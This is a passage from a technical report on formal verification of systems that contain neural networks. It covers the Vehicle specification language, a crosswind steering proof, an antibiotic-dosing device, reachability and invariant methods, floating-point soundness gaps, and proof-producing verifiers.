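The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in the test. An earlier system that also trained language models on seL4 proofs had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. In the same study, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. It states that swapping two access permissions never leaves a pointer to memory that is no longer valid. Both models cited lemmas that don't exist, which did no harm because Isabelle rejected the attempts.

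People wrote the theorem statements in this test. A perfect score would mean that the code meets the 3,000-line specification, but someone would still have to judge whether that specification describes a secure system.

### From a photograph to a formal problem

A theorem prover receives the statement to be proved before the network starts work. When the input is a photograph, the network writes the formal description, so there is no earlier formal text to compare it with. A person can check the description against the scene and correct it, but a robot working alone can't rely on this.

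He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on photographs of real blocks and on simulated rooms. They measured whether the models' PDDL files compiled, whether a planner found a plan, and whether that plan worked from the true initial state. Every file compiled. The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones; they might report that a block was clear but not that it was on the table. GPT-5.2 largely avoided such errors in simple scenes but still had trouble with rooms it had to piece together from several pictures. *Planning with Vision-Language Models and a Use Case in Robot-Assisted Teaching* (2025) also found no syntax errors in files written from images, but some of the files reversed the order of a stack.

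The researchers knew the true initial state in these tests because they had set up or simulated the scenes, but a robot in use has only its sensors. Classical PDDL treats every fact missing from the initial state as false, so "nothing is on a" and "the camera could not see the top of a" look the same in a problem file. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report the second case as unknown, but then either the planner must accept problems with unknown facts or the robot must look again before it plans.

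An engineer can work backwards from the plan to reduce the number of facts that perception must get right. "Pick up a, stack a on b" needs only four: a is on the table, a is clear, b is clear and the hand is empty. If these hold, the plan works wherever the other objects are. The robot could check them just before it moves, and in the example the check would have to show that "a is clear" is false. Running the same network on the same photograph would probably repeat the mistake. A camera on the other side of the table, or a sensor in the hand that registers the weight of two blocks instead of one, would be more likely to reveal it.

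## Programs that call a neural network

A program can call a neural network like any other function. For example, a steering program can pass two distance readings to a network, receive a number, and add it to the car's sideways velocity. An engineer can use the compositional rule to prove such a program safe, but the program and the network usually work with different numbers.

### Encoding, calling and decoding

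Networks learn best when their inputs lie in a small standard range, so programs encode their values before the call and decode the result afterwards. In the crosswind car from the start of this report, readings between −4 and 4 metres become numbers between 0 and 1:

encode(x) = (x + 4)/8

A reading of 2 metres becomes 0.75. The network outputs a change in velocity, which needs no decoding. In another program, decoding might turn three scores into "brake", "coast" or "accelerate".

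*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) splits the safety proof into three statements. Let Q be a property in the program's own units, and P a property in the network's rescaled numbers.

1. The program is safe with any function that has property Q.
2. For any network with property P, encoding the input, running the network and decoding the output gives a function with property Q.
3. The trained network has property P.

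The first and third statements are the two halves of the compositional rule, and the second connects them. The first is suited to an interactive theorem prover and the third to a network verifier.

### The embedding gap

Neither kind of tool is well suited to the second statement. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap, because "embedding" is another word for the encoding step. Network verifiers aren't designed to reason about arbitrary encoding and decoding code, or about values such as categories. In a theorem prover, a person would have to write out P by hand, and P can be enormous for a network with tens of thousands of inputs.

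The car shows how P becomes hard to read even with two inputs. If s′ is the current reading and s the previous one, Q is the contract stated earlier:

if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

Let x₁ and x₂ be the encoded readings and y the network's output. Replacing s′ with 8x₁ − 4 and s with 8x₂ − 4 gives P:

if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < y + 16x₁ − 8x₂ < 5.25

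An expert on cars could check Q but would struggle to see that P is about a road. If an engineer later changed the encoding to cover readings from −5 to 5 metres, every number in P would change but Q would stay the same.

Engineers also need the property in the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover. They usually write it separately for each, then judge informally whether the three versions agree.

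### One specification, three translations

Vehicle is a language for writing the property once, in the program's units. The specification for the car declares a network with two inputs and one output, defines the encoding, and states Q. A compiler translates the specification for each tool.

For training, the compiler produces a penalty function that measures how badly a network breaks the property. In one version, the penalty is the amount by which the network exceeds the limit. If |controller(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| is 1.75 for some pair of readings and the limit is 1.25, the penalty is 0.5. As with other training penalties, using it doesn't guarantee that the finished network satisfies the property.

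For verification, the compiler works out P and sends it to the exact verifier Marabou as two searches, one for inputs that break the upper limit and one for inputs that break the lower limit. If Marabou proves that no such inputs exist, the network has the property. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres, so 0.9 appears as a reading of 3.2.

Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can. It rejects conditions that multiply two unknown values and conditions of the form "for every x there is a y". Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the compiler also reports which part caused the problem.

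For the theorem prover, the compiler exports Q together with a function whose inner workings are hidden, because representing the network itself would be impractical. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest networks anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred neurons. Vehicle also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails until Marabou has checked the new network.

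Daggitt and colleagues proved in the theorem prover Agda that the translations used for training and verification preserve the meaning of the specification, but their proof did not cover the export to theorem provers.

### The crosswind proof

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car has to stay within 3 metres of the centre line. As before, each shift in the wind is at most 1 and each sensor error at most 0.25. The model updates four quantities in order:

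- new wind = old wind + shift
- new position = old position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

The network never receives the wind speed, so it has to rely on the last two readings, which show roughly how far the car has just moved.

Let p and p′ be the previous and current positions, e and e′ the sensor errors in the two readings, c the controller's output, and d the next shift in the wind. The last movement, p′ − p, was the sum of the old velocity and the wind. The next movement is the same sum plus c and d, so

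next position = p′ + (p′ − p) + c + d = 2p′ − p + c + d

The true positions are p′ = s′ − e′ and p = s − e. Substituting them gives

next position = (c + 2s′ − s) + (e − 2e′) + d

These are the three terms bounded earlier: less than 1.25 for the network, at most 0.75 for the sensor and at most 1 for the wind. Their sum is below 3, so the car is still on the road.

For example, suppose the car has moved from 1 metre to 2 metres from the centre, and the sensor reports 1 and then 2.25. A controller that exactly follows the formula s − 2s′ outputs −3.5. The car then moves 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 metres, plus the shift in the wind, which takes it to −0.5 metres plus the shift. The half-metre error is twice the sensor's 0.25-metre error.

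By induction, this argument covers a drive of any length. The base case is the car's first position, which equals the first shift in the wind and is therefore at most 1 metre from the centre.

The same sum shows how accurate the parts have to be:

network tolerance + 3 × sensor error + wind shift ≤ 3

If the sensor could be off by 0.5 metres, the network would have to stay within 0.5 of the steering formula instead of 1.25. If the sensor could be off by two thirds of a metre or more, the network would have no tolerance left, and the engineer would need a better sensor or a different argument.

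Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy example. A simple formula already steers it safely, and a real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and follow a route. They see the wider challenge as designing systems in which engineers can verify the safety requirements while the network optimises everything else.

### Export to four theorem provers

In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from Agda to three more theorem provers, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and completed the crosswind proof in all four. Each translation took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 lines for Vehicle's connections to training and verification tools.

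The choice of prover affects what people can prove. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers in Agda. This is sound only if the network avoids functions such as tanh, whose values are usually irrational. Rocq has large libraries for calculus, which engineers need for systems that change continuously.

The four versions also differ in how they record the verifier's result. The Rocq and Imandra versions state the network's property as an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof. The Isabelle/HOL version states it as an explicit assumption of the theorems that use it. Only the Agda and Rocq versions include the fingerprint check, so users of the other two have to confirm for themselves that they are deploying the verified network.

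### A device that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues then used Rocq for a medical device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons computes each dose from five numbers: the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

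The proof uses a standard model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, and kₑ is the rate at which the body removes it. The concentration rises, peaks at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls.

The device must wait at least until this peak before giving another dose. The drug from earlier doses is then already declining, so the total can never exceed the concentration at the moment of the new dose plus the new dose's peak. The network's contract is therefore

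current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

If every dose meets this condition, induction on the number of doses proves the theorem. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long.

The generated Rocq file has kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, a safe limit of 30 and a gap of 2 time units between doses. With these values, a dose peaks after about 0.25 time units and adds 0.0415 times its size to the concentration. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give a dose of up to about 240.

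Marabou can't compute exponentials, so the specification replaces the two exponentials at the peak with decimal bounds, such as 0.4149 and 0.415. Rocq proves that the true values lie between these bounds.

The theorem depends on several things that Rocq doesn't check:

- Marabou's answer. Rocq accepts it as an axiom, and verifiers can have bugs, as the annual competition showed. Daggitt and colleagues hope to have verifiers produce proofs that a theorem prover can check.
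- Vehicle's translation. The team argues that the risk of a mismatch is low because the language is small.
- The patient model. The Rocq argument works for any positive, unequal rates, but Marabou checked the network for one set of values. If a patient's V were 8 instead of 10, a dose of 240 at a concentration of 20 would lead to a peak of about 32.4.

The contract also limits which patients the proof covers. It assumes an age of 18 to 89, a weight of 50 to 100 kilograms and a temperature of 36.5 to 40, so the proof doesn't apply to a patient who weighs 45 kilograms.

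Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, which forced a further change to the verified property. For concentrations up to 29.7, the property is the one above. Between 29.7 and 30, it only requires the dose to be below 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose could raise the peak to about 30.00004, which is more than the theorem allows. The excess is medically trivial, but it leaves a small gap between the two halves of the proof. Verifying the network against a slightly lower limit would close the gap.

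The theorem also covers only overdoses. A network that always gave a minute dose would satisfy it without treating the infection.

### Following the network and the physics together

Joint reachability analysis requires neither a contract for the network nor a written proof. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe a tool that works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all possible initial states, such as ranges of positions and speeds.
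2. Compute a set that contains every output the network could give for those states.
3. Use the model of the physical system to compute a set that contains every state one step later.
4. Check whether this set includes an unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

The team applied the tool to a network that controls a car's speed behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front brakes suddenly, and the gap must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. When the front vehicle started at 29 to 30 metres per second, the tool proved the system safe in 9.6 seconds. At starting speeds below 27 metres per second, the system was unsafe. The team had trained the network on a model without friction. When they added a small friction term, every case they tested became unsafe.

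These results cover 50 steps, or five seconds of driving. Daggitt and colleagues report that current tools of this kind rarely go beyond a few hundred steps. If the tool slightly enlarges the set at each step, the set can eventually grow to include unsafe states that the real system never reaches. Even without this growth, each round proves safety for only one more step, unless the tool finds that a new set contains only states it has already covered.

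The crosswind car would be difficult for this method. The wind changes by up to 1 per step, so after 50 steps it can be anywhere from −50 to 50. The car stays on the road because its own velocity almost cancels the wind. A tool that stored separate ranges for the two would include cases where both point in the same direction, and would report that the car might leave the road. Tracking the relationship between them would avoid this error, but the set of possible wind speeds would still grow at every step. The induction proof does not need to bound the wind, because the wind speed cancels out of the equation for the next position.

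Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate part of the induction. An engineer proposes an invariant, a condition that should hold at the start and remain true after every step. Their algorithm then looks for a contract for the network:

1. A network verifier computes a range for the outputs over all states that satisfy the invariant.
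2. A general logic solver checks whether every output in that range keeps the invariant true.
3. If not, the algorithm splits the states into smaller groups and computes a separate range for each.

The splitting matters because a single range for all outputs is often too weak. The crosswind controller's output can be anywhere from about −10 to 10, depending on the readings. A contract with only that range would allow the controller to push a car at the right edge of the road 10 metres further right, so the contract has to relate each output to the inputs that produced it.

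In the case studies, the algorithm finished within seconds for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. Checking the network and its surroundings as a single formula took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. The engineer still has to find the invariant, which can be the hardest part of the proof.

### Networks inside a proved envelope

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each state. They prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. They then use a known method to turn the envelope into a formula for the network. If the network satisfies this formula wherever the system's invariant holds, the safety proof also covers the network.

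Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a simplified car that must keep its position p above 0. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows any v that satisfies

p + T·v > 0

If p is 2 metres and T is half a second, v must be above −4 metres per second. The car moves in a straight line at constant speed between decisions, so if its position is positive at both ends of the interval, it is positive throughout. The network therefore has to satisfy

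if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0

This condition is linear, so an ordinary verifier could check it. More realistic systems lead to nonlinear conditions. For example, a car that approaches another at relative speed v and can brake at rate B needs a gap of at least v²/(2B). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 40 metres. If the car may coast for a tenth of a second before its next decision, it needs 42 metres.

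Most network verifiers don't accept squared terms, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and run an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples it finds may exist only because of this approximation. Around each counterexample, a ReLU network behaves like a single linear function, so an exact solver can check the original curved condition there without encoding the whole network.

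They used this method on networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 neurons, or 270 ReLUs in total. These were the largest networks the team had verified, though they are much smaller than networks that process camera images. The other aircraft flew level, and the team left out the advisory "clear of conflict". They checked eight cases, one for each previous advisory, and each took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. The networks were safe in two cases and unsafe in six, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples in each unsafe case. In one example, the network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

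Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a highway simulator in which a network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. They proved the envelope safe for a trip of any length, but neither of the two networks they trained satisfied the resulting formula. They also found that "brake" didn't always slow the car in the simulator's default configuration, so a proof that the network chose "brake" would not have shown that the car was safe. The command lowered the target speed by one level, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate.

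If a network fails the check, software can still use the formula to test each action while the system runs, and replace an unsafe action with one that the envelope allows, such as braking.

Daggitt and colleagues point out that this approach joins the KeYmaera X proof and the verifier's result with a pen-and-paper argument, whereas Vehicle brings the network's property into the theorem prover. However, Vehicle can't yet pass curved conditions to a suitable verifier.

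### A program that looks for pedestrians

In all these examples, the network's inputs are measured quantities: distances, speeds, heights or a drug concentration. The safety requirement uses the same quantities, and the encoding only changes their scale, so an engineer can write the network's property as a short formula.

A program might instead brake when a network finds a pedestrian in a camera image. It is easy to prove the first of the three statements, that the program brakes for every pedestrian if the function it calls always returns "yes" when one is present. But nobody can write the corresponding property P over pixels, so the verifier has no property to check. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Vehicle hard to apply to vision and language.

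The crosswind car's sensor can be wrong too, but in the model its reading is always within 0.25 metres of the true position, and the proof allows for that error. A yes-or-no answer has no such margin, so if a pedestrian is present and the network returns "no", the program receives the opposite of the truth. An engineer who assumed that this never happens would be assuming most of what they want to prove.

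*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that searches photographs for people holding baseball bats and cuts out a picture of each person. In a photograph of three people holding bats, the object detector misses the middle person's bat, so the program's output is wrong even though its logic is right.

Their tool handles such errors by having the network return a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to make the sets large enough to contain the true answer with a stated probability. The program then runs on every combination of these answers. Suppose a program counts the handwritten digits above 5 in a list, and the network returns {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The count is 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8, so the program returns {2, 3}. The number of combinations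 grows quickly with the number of images, so five images with four possible answers each give 1,024.

Barnaby and colleagues use these sets to work out which program a user wants, but a braking program could use them as well. It would brake unless the set contained only "no". If the set included the true answer for 99.9 per cent of images, the program would miss a pedestrian in at most 0.1 per cent of all images.

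As with the encoder's error rates for red lights, an average over all images can hide a high error rate on the images that matter. If only 1 per cent of images show a pedestrian, the program could still miss one pedestrian in ten. The engineer would have to choose the sets using images that show pedestrians.

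## Differences between the verified model and the running software

Most network verifiers prove theorems about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The software that runs the network in a car, for example, uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it must round the results of most operations. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. The Vehicle tool addresses the embedding gap but not the implementation gap.

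### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The concept encoder computes the logit for "red light present" by adding 100, 0.4 and −100, and a logit above 0 counts as "present". The exact sum is 0.4.

- If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Subtracting 100 leaves 0, so it reports no red light.
- If it adds 100 and −100 first, it gets 0. Adding 0.4 then gives 0.4, so it reports a red light.

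Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, so rounding can erase a small number added to a large one. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1 with 64-bit ones.

Engineers often do not know the order in which the running software adds numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and that software may choose a different algorithm for the same layer depending on the workload. The ONNX file format does not specify an order.

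Rounding can also break a strict inequality in a contract. The earlier theorem about the braking car assumes that red is above 0.75. If the exact encoder gives 0.75000001, the program rounds it to 0.75, the nearest 32-bit number, and the assumption fails. The two scores then tie if the road is clear and there is no car in front.

Rounding can make a function decrease where it should increase. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. If a model passed a concept's value through SoftSign, a proof in exact arithmetic that raising the value never lowers the score might not hold for the running program.

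Hard concepts can prevent rounding errors in the calculation that uses them. If red, car and clear are each 0 or 1, every step in computing 4·red + 3·car − 2·clear − 1 gives a small whole number, which a computer stores exactly. The table of eight cases therefore holds in the running program, whatever the order of addition. Rounding in the encoder may still push a logit across the threshold.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

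A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds for the exact network, even if the verifier uses floating-point numbers. A practically sound verifier gives bounds that contain every output the running program can produce.

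In the three-digit example, if a verifier adds 100 and −100 first, its interval for the logit contains only 0.4. That is correct for the exact network, but the program may output 0. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would also give 0.4.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its answers could depend on the number format or the order of addition. The altered networks classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in some set-ups but only 0.1 per cent in others. Sometimes switching from a CPU to a GPU, or changing how many images the program handled at once, was enough to cause the difference.

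None of the verifiers was practically sound. All ten configurations failed to detect that a different number format would change the answers. They also all missed a change that occurs only when numbers are added in a few particular orders, although none of the tested set-ups used those orders. The networks were built to expose the problem, so these results do not measure how often it affects ordinary networks.

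Szász and colleagues explain what a practically sound verifier would need, though they do not offer one. If the program always uses the same known order of addition, number format and rounding rule, bound propagation can follow them exactly. Otherwise, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest output. They suspect this problem is NP-hard and prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest output.

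### Leaving a margin for rounding

An engineer can also add a margin to the contract. Rounding to a 32-bit number changes a result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. In the braking score, each term goes through at most four roundings, and the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 10. The total error is therefore below

10 × 4 × 0.00000006 = 0.0000024

in any order of addition. If the contract requires red to be above 0.750001 instead of 0.75, the exact score difference is above 0.000004, and the program always brakes. With 16-bit numbers, red would have to be above about 0.755. Constraint layers that meet their limits only to a tolerance need a similar margin.

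The margin is harder to calculate for an encoder, because each layer amplifies the errors of the layers before it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for robustness certificates. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the lead of the top class over another class can change as the input changes. If the lead is m, no input within a distance ε can change the answer of the exact network as long as m > L·ε. Murray's condition for the running program is

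m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m is now the lead that the program computes. E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. Suppose m is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. This leaves 0.14 for rounding, so the certificate holds if E₁ and E₂ are 0.02 each but not if they are 0.08 each.

Murray tested whether rounding leads to false certificates in practice, using an existing, formally verified certifier. On three ordinary image networks, a search found false certificates only for inputs between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 apart, and none for test images at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered networks, the search found false certificates for 0.25 to 7.9 per cent of the certified test images. The certifier could not detect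 the alterations because the altered and ordinary networks behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified with and without the allowance for 32-bit rounding. For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers and used the measured differences to tighten the error limits.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, calculated limits | 32-bit, with measurements |
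|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| EMNIST (62 types of character) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| EMNIST (47 types of character) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the error limits grow with the overall size of the input values, which are much larger relative to ε on that dataset. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 types of character has the same design. With 64-bit numbers, allowing for these errors does not reduce the number of certified inputs, but with 16-bit numbers the method certifies none.

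Each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for 32-bit rounding, certified almost nothing in its 32-bit mode on four of the five image networks.

Murray's error limits hold for any order of addition, so they address one of the problems Szász and colleagues identified. They assume a known number format and standard rounding, and do not cover specialised chips that combine several operations. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that computes the certificates is unverified.

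### Proofs that another program can check

A margin for rounding does not protect against bugs in the verifier, which most of the tools in the 2026 competition had. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), modern verifiers are so complex that proving one correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof of each answer, which a much simpler program can check.

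A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier can supply a list of multipliers. Suppose it has to prove that the braking score difference d is positive when red is at least 0.8 and the other concepts lie between 0 and 1. It supplies the multipliers 4, 3 and 2 for these inequalities:

- red − 0.8 ≥ 0
- car ≥ 0
- 1 − clear ≥ 0

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 4·red + 3·car − 2·clear ≥ 1.2, so d is at least 0.2. The checker only has to repeat this arithmetic, however the verifier found the multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, which avoids rounding in the check.

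For a network with ReLUs, the proof is a tree of case splits, and each final case has its own list of multipliers. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes such proofs in a standard format. An independent checker then tests them in exact arithmetic.

More than 99 per cent of PICID's proofs were valid. In one case, PICID reported that no counterexample existed although another tool had found one. The proof contained a marked gap at the steps PICID could not justify, so users could tell not to rely on the answer. The checker also rejected two other proofs.

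These proofs make verification slower. On 180 problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, PICID solved 155 within the time limit, while NeuralSAT, which writes less detailed proofs, solved all of them. But checkers confirmed 98 of PICID's proofs and only 58 of NeuralSAT's. The largest networks in the PICID tests had about a thousand neurons.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), producing proofs takes extra computing resources because the proofs use a lot of memory and verifiers have to switch off optimisations that they cannot justify in a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method for removing unnecessary proof steps. The method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

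The checker can have bugs too. Researchers have built a formally verified one, but Isac and colleagues note that it works only for small networks because it does not support basic optimisations. PICID's proofs also leave out its first step, in which it simplifies the problem. Because the proofs describe the network without rounding, even a fully checked proof does not cover rounding in the running program.

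### Verifying the code itself

General software verifiers can analyse a network's C code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. The programs ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
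|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right about 11 per cent of the programs and wrong about 3 per cent, and gave no answer for the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo declared unsafe programs safe, which it did ten times.

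The tools did best on single layers, where they gave correct answers 42 per cent of the time on average. The average was below 10 per cent for whole networks and 3 per cent for a set of networks for control tasks. In one group of networks, most of the ones ESBMC solved had only four neurons per layer.

Some errors occurred because the tools did not have the code for functions such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more answers than before, but most of them were wrong.

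Progress has been uneven. The team, which helps develop ESBMC, ran versions dating from 2018 to 2026 on the same programs. Wrong answers jumped in 2022 and 2023 because of a bug in an unrelated part of the tool. Nobody noticed the bug until the team released an earlier version of the benchmark, and wrong answers then fell from 295 to none in 2024. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers in 2024, 231 in 2025 (with ten wrong) and 114 in 2026 (with none wrong). Several other tools also improved sharply after the first benchmark became part of an annual competition.

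Changing the arithmetic could make the problem easier. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if the numbers stay within range, so some engineers convert networks to 8-bit integers, but verifying them requires different methods from those used for real numbers. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes hardware that computes with real numbers, so that proofs about exact networks would apply directly. The design is still exploratory.

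### The case for programming-language support

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these problems call for better programming languages as well as faster verifiers. They list five things a tool should provide: precise definitions of its input formats, a link between the program's values and the network's, a link between the verified network and the running code, checkable proofs, and support for training. In 2025 no tool provided all five, and α,β-CROWN provided none.

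One proposed ideal is a single language for training, running and verifying networks, with data types that can express detailed properties. If a specification required exact real numbers, the compiler would reject a program that used floating-point numbers. A specification that allowed rounding would have to state the rounding rules. But most machine-learning software depends on existing numerical libraries, which engineers could no longer use unless someone verified them first.

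As a more realistic first step, they suggest keeping existing tools and giving each a formal interface that specifies its behaviour and, where possible, supplies proofs. This would give the verification tools contracts of their own. For the braking car, the encoder's contract could then include the number format and the order of addition, which a practically sound verifier needs.

A better language would not make proofs easy to find. Software verifiers that can process a network's C code still leave most programs undecided.
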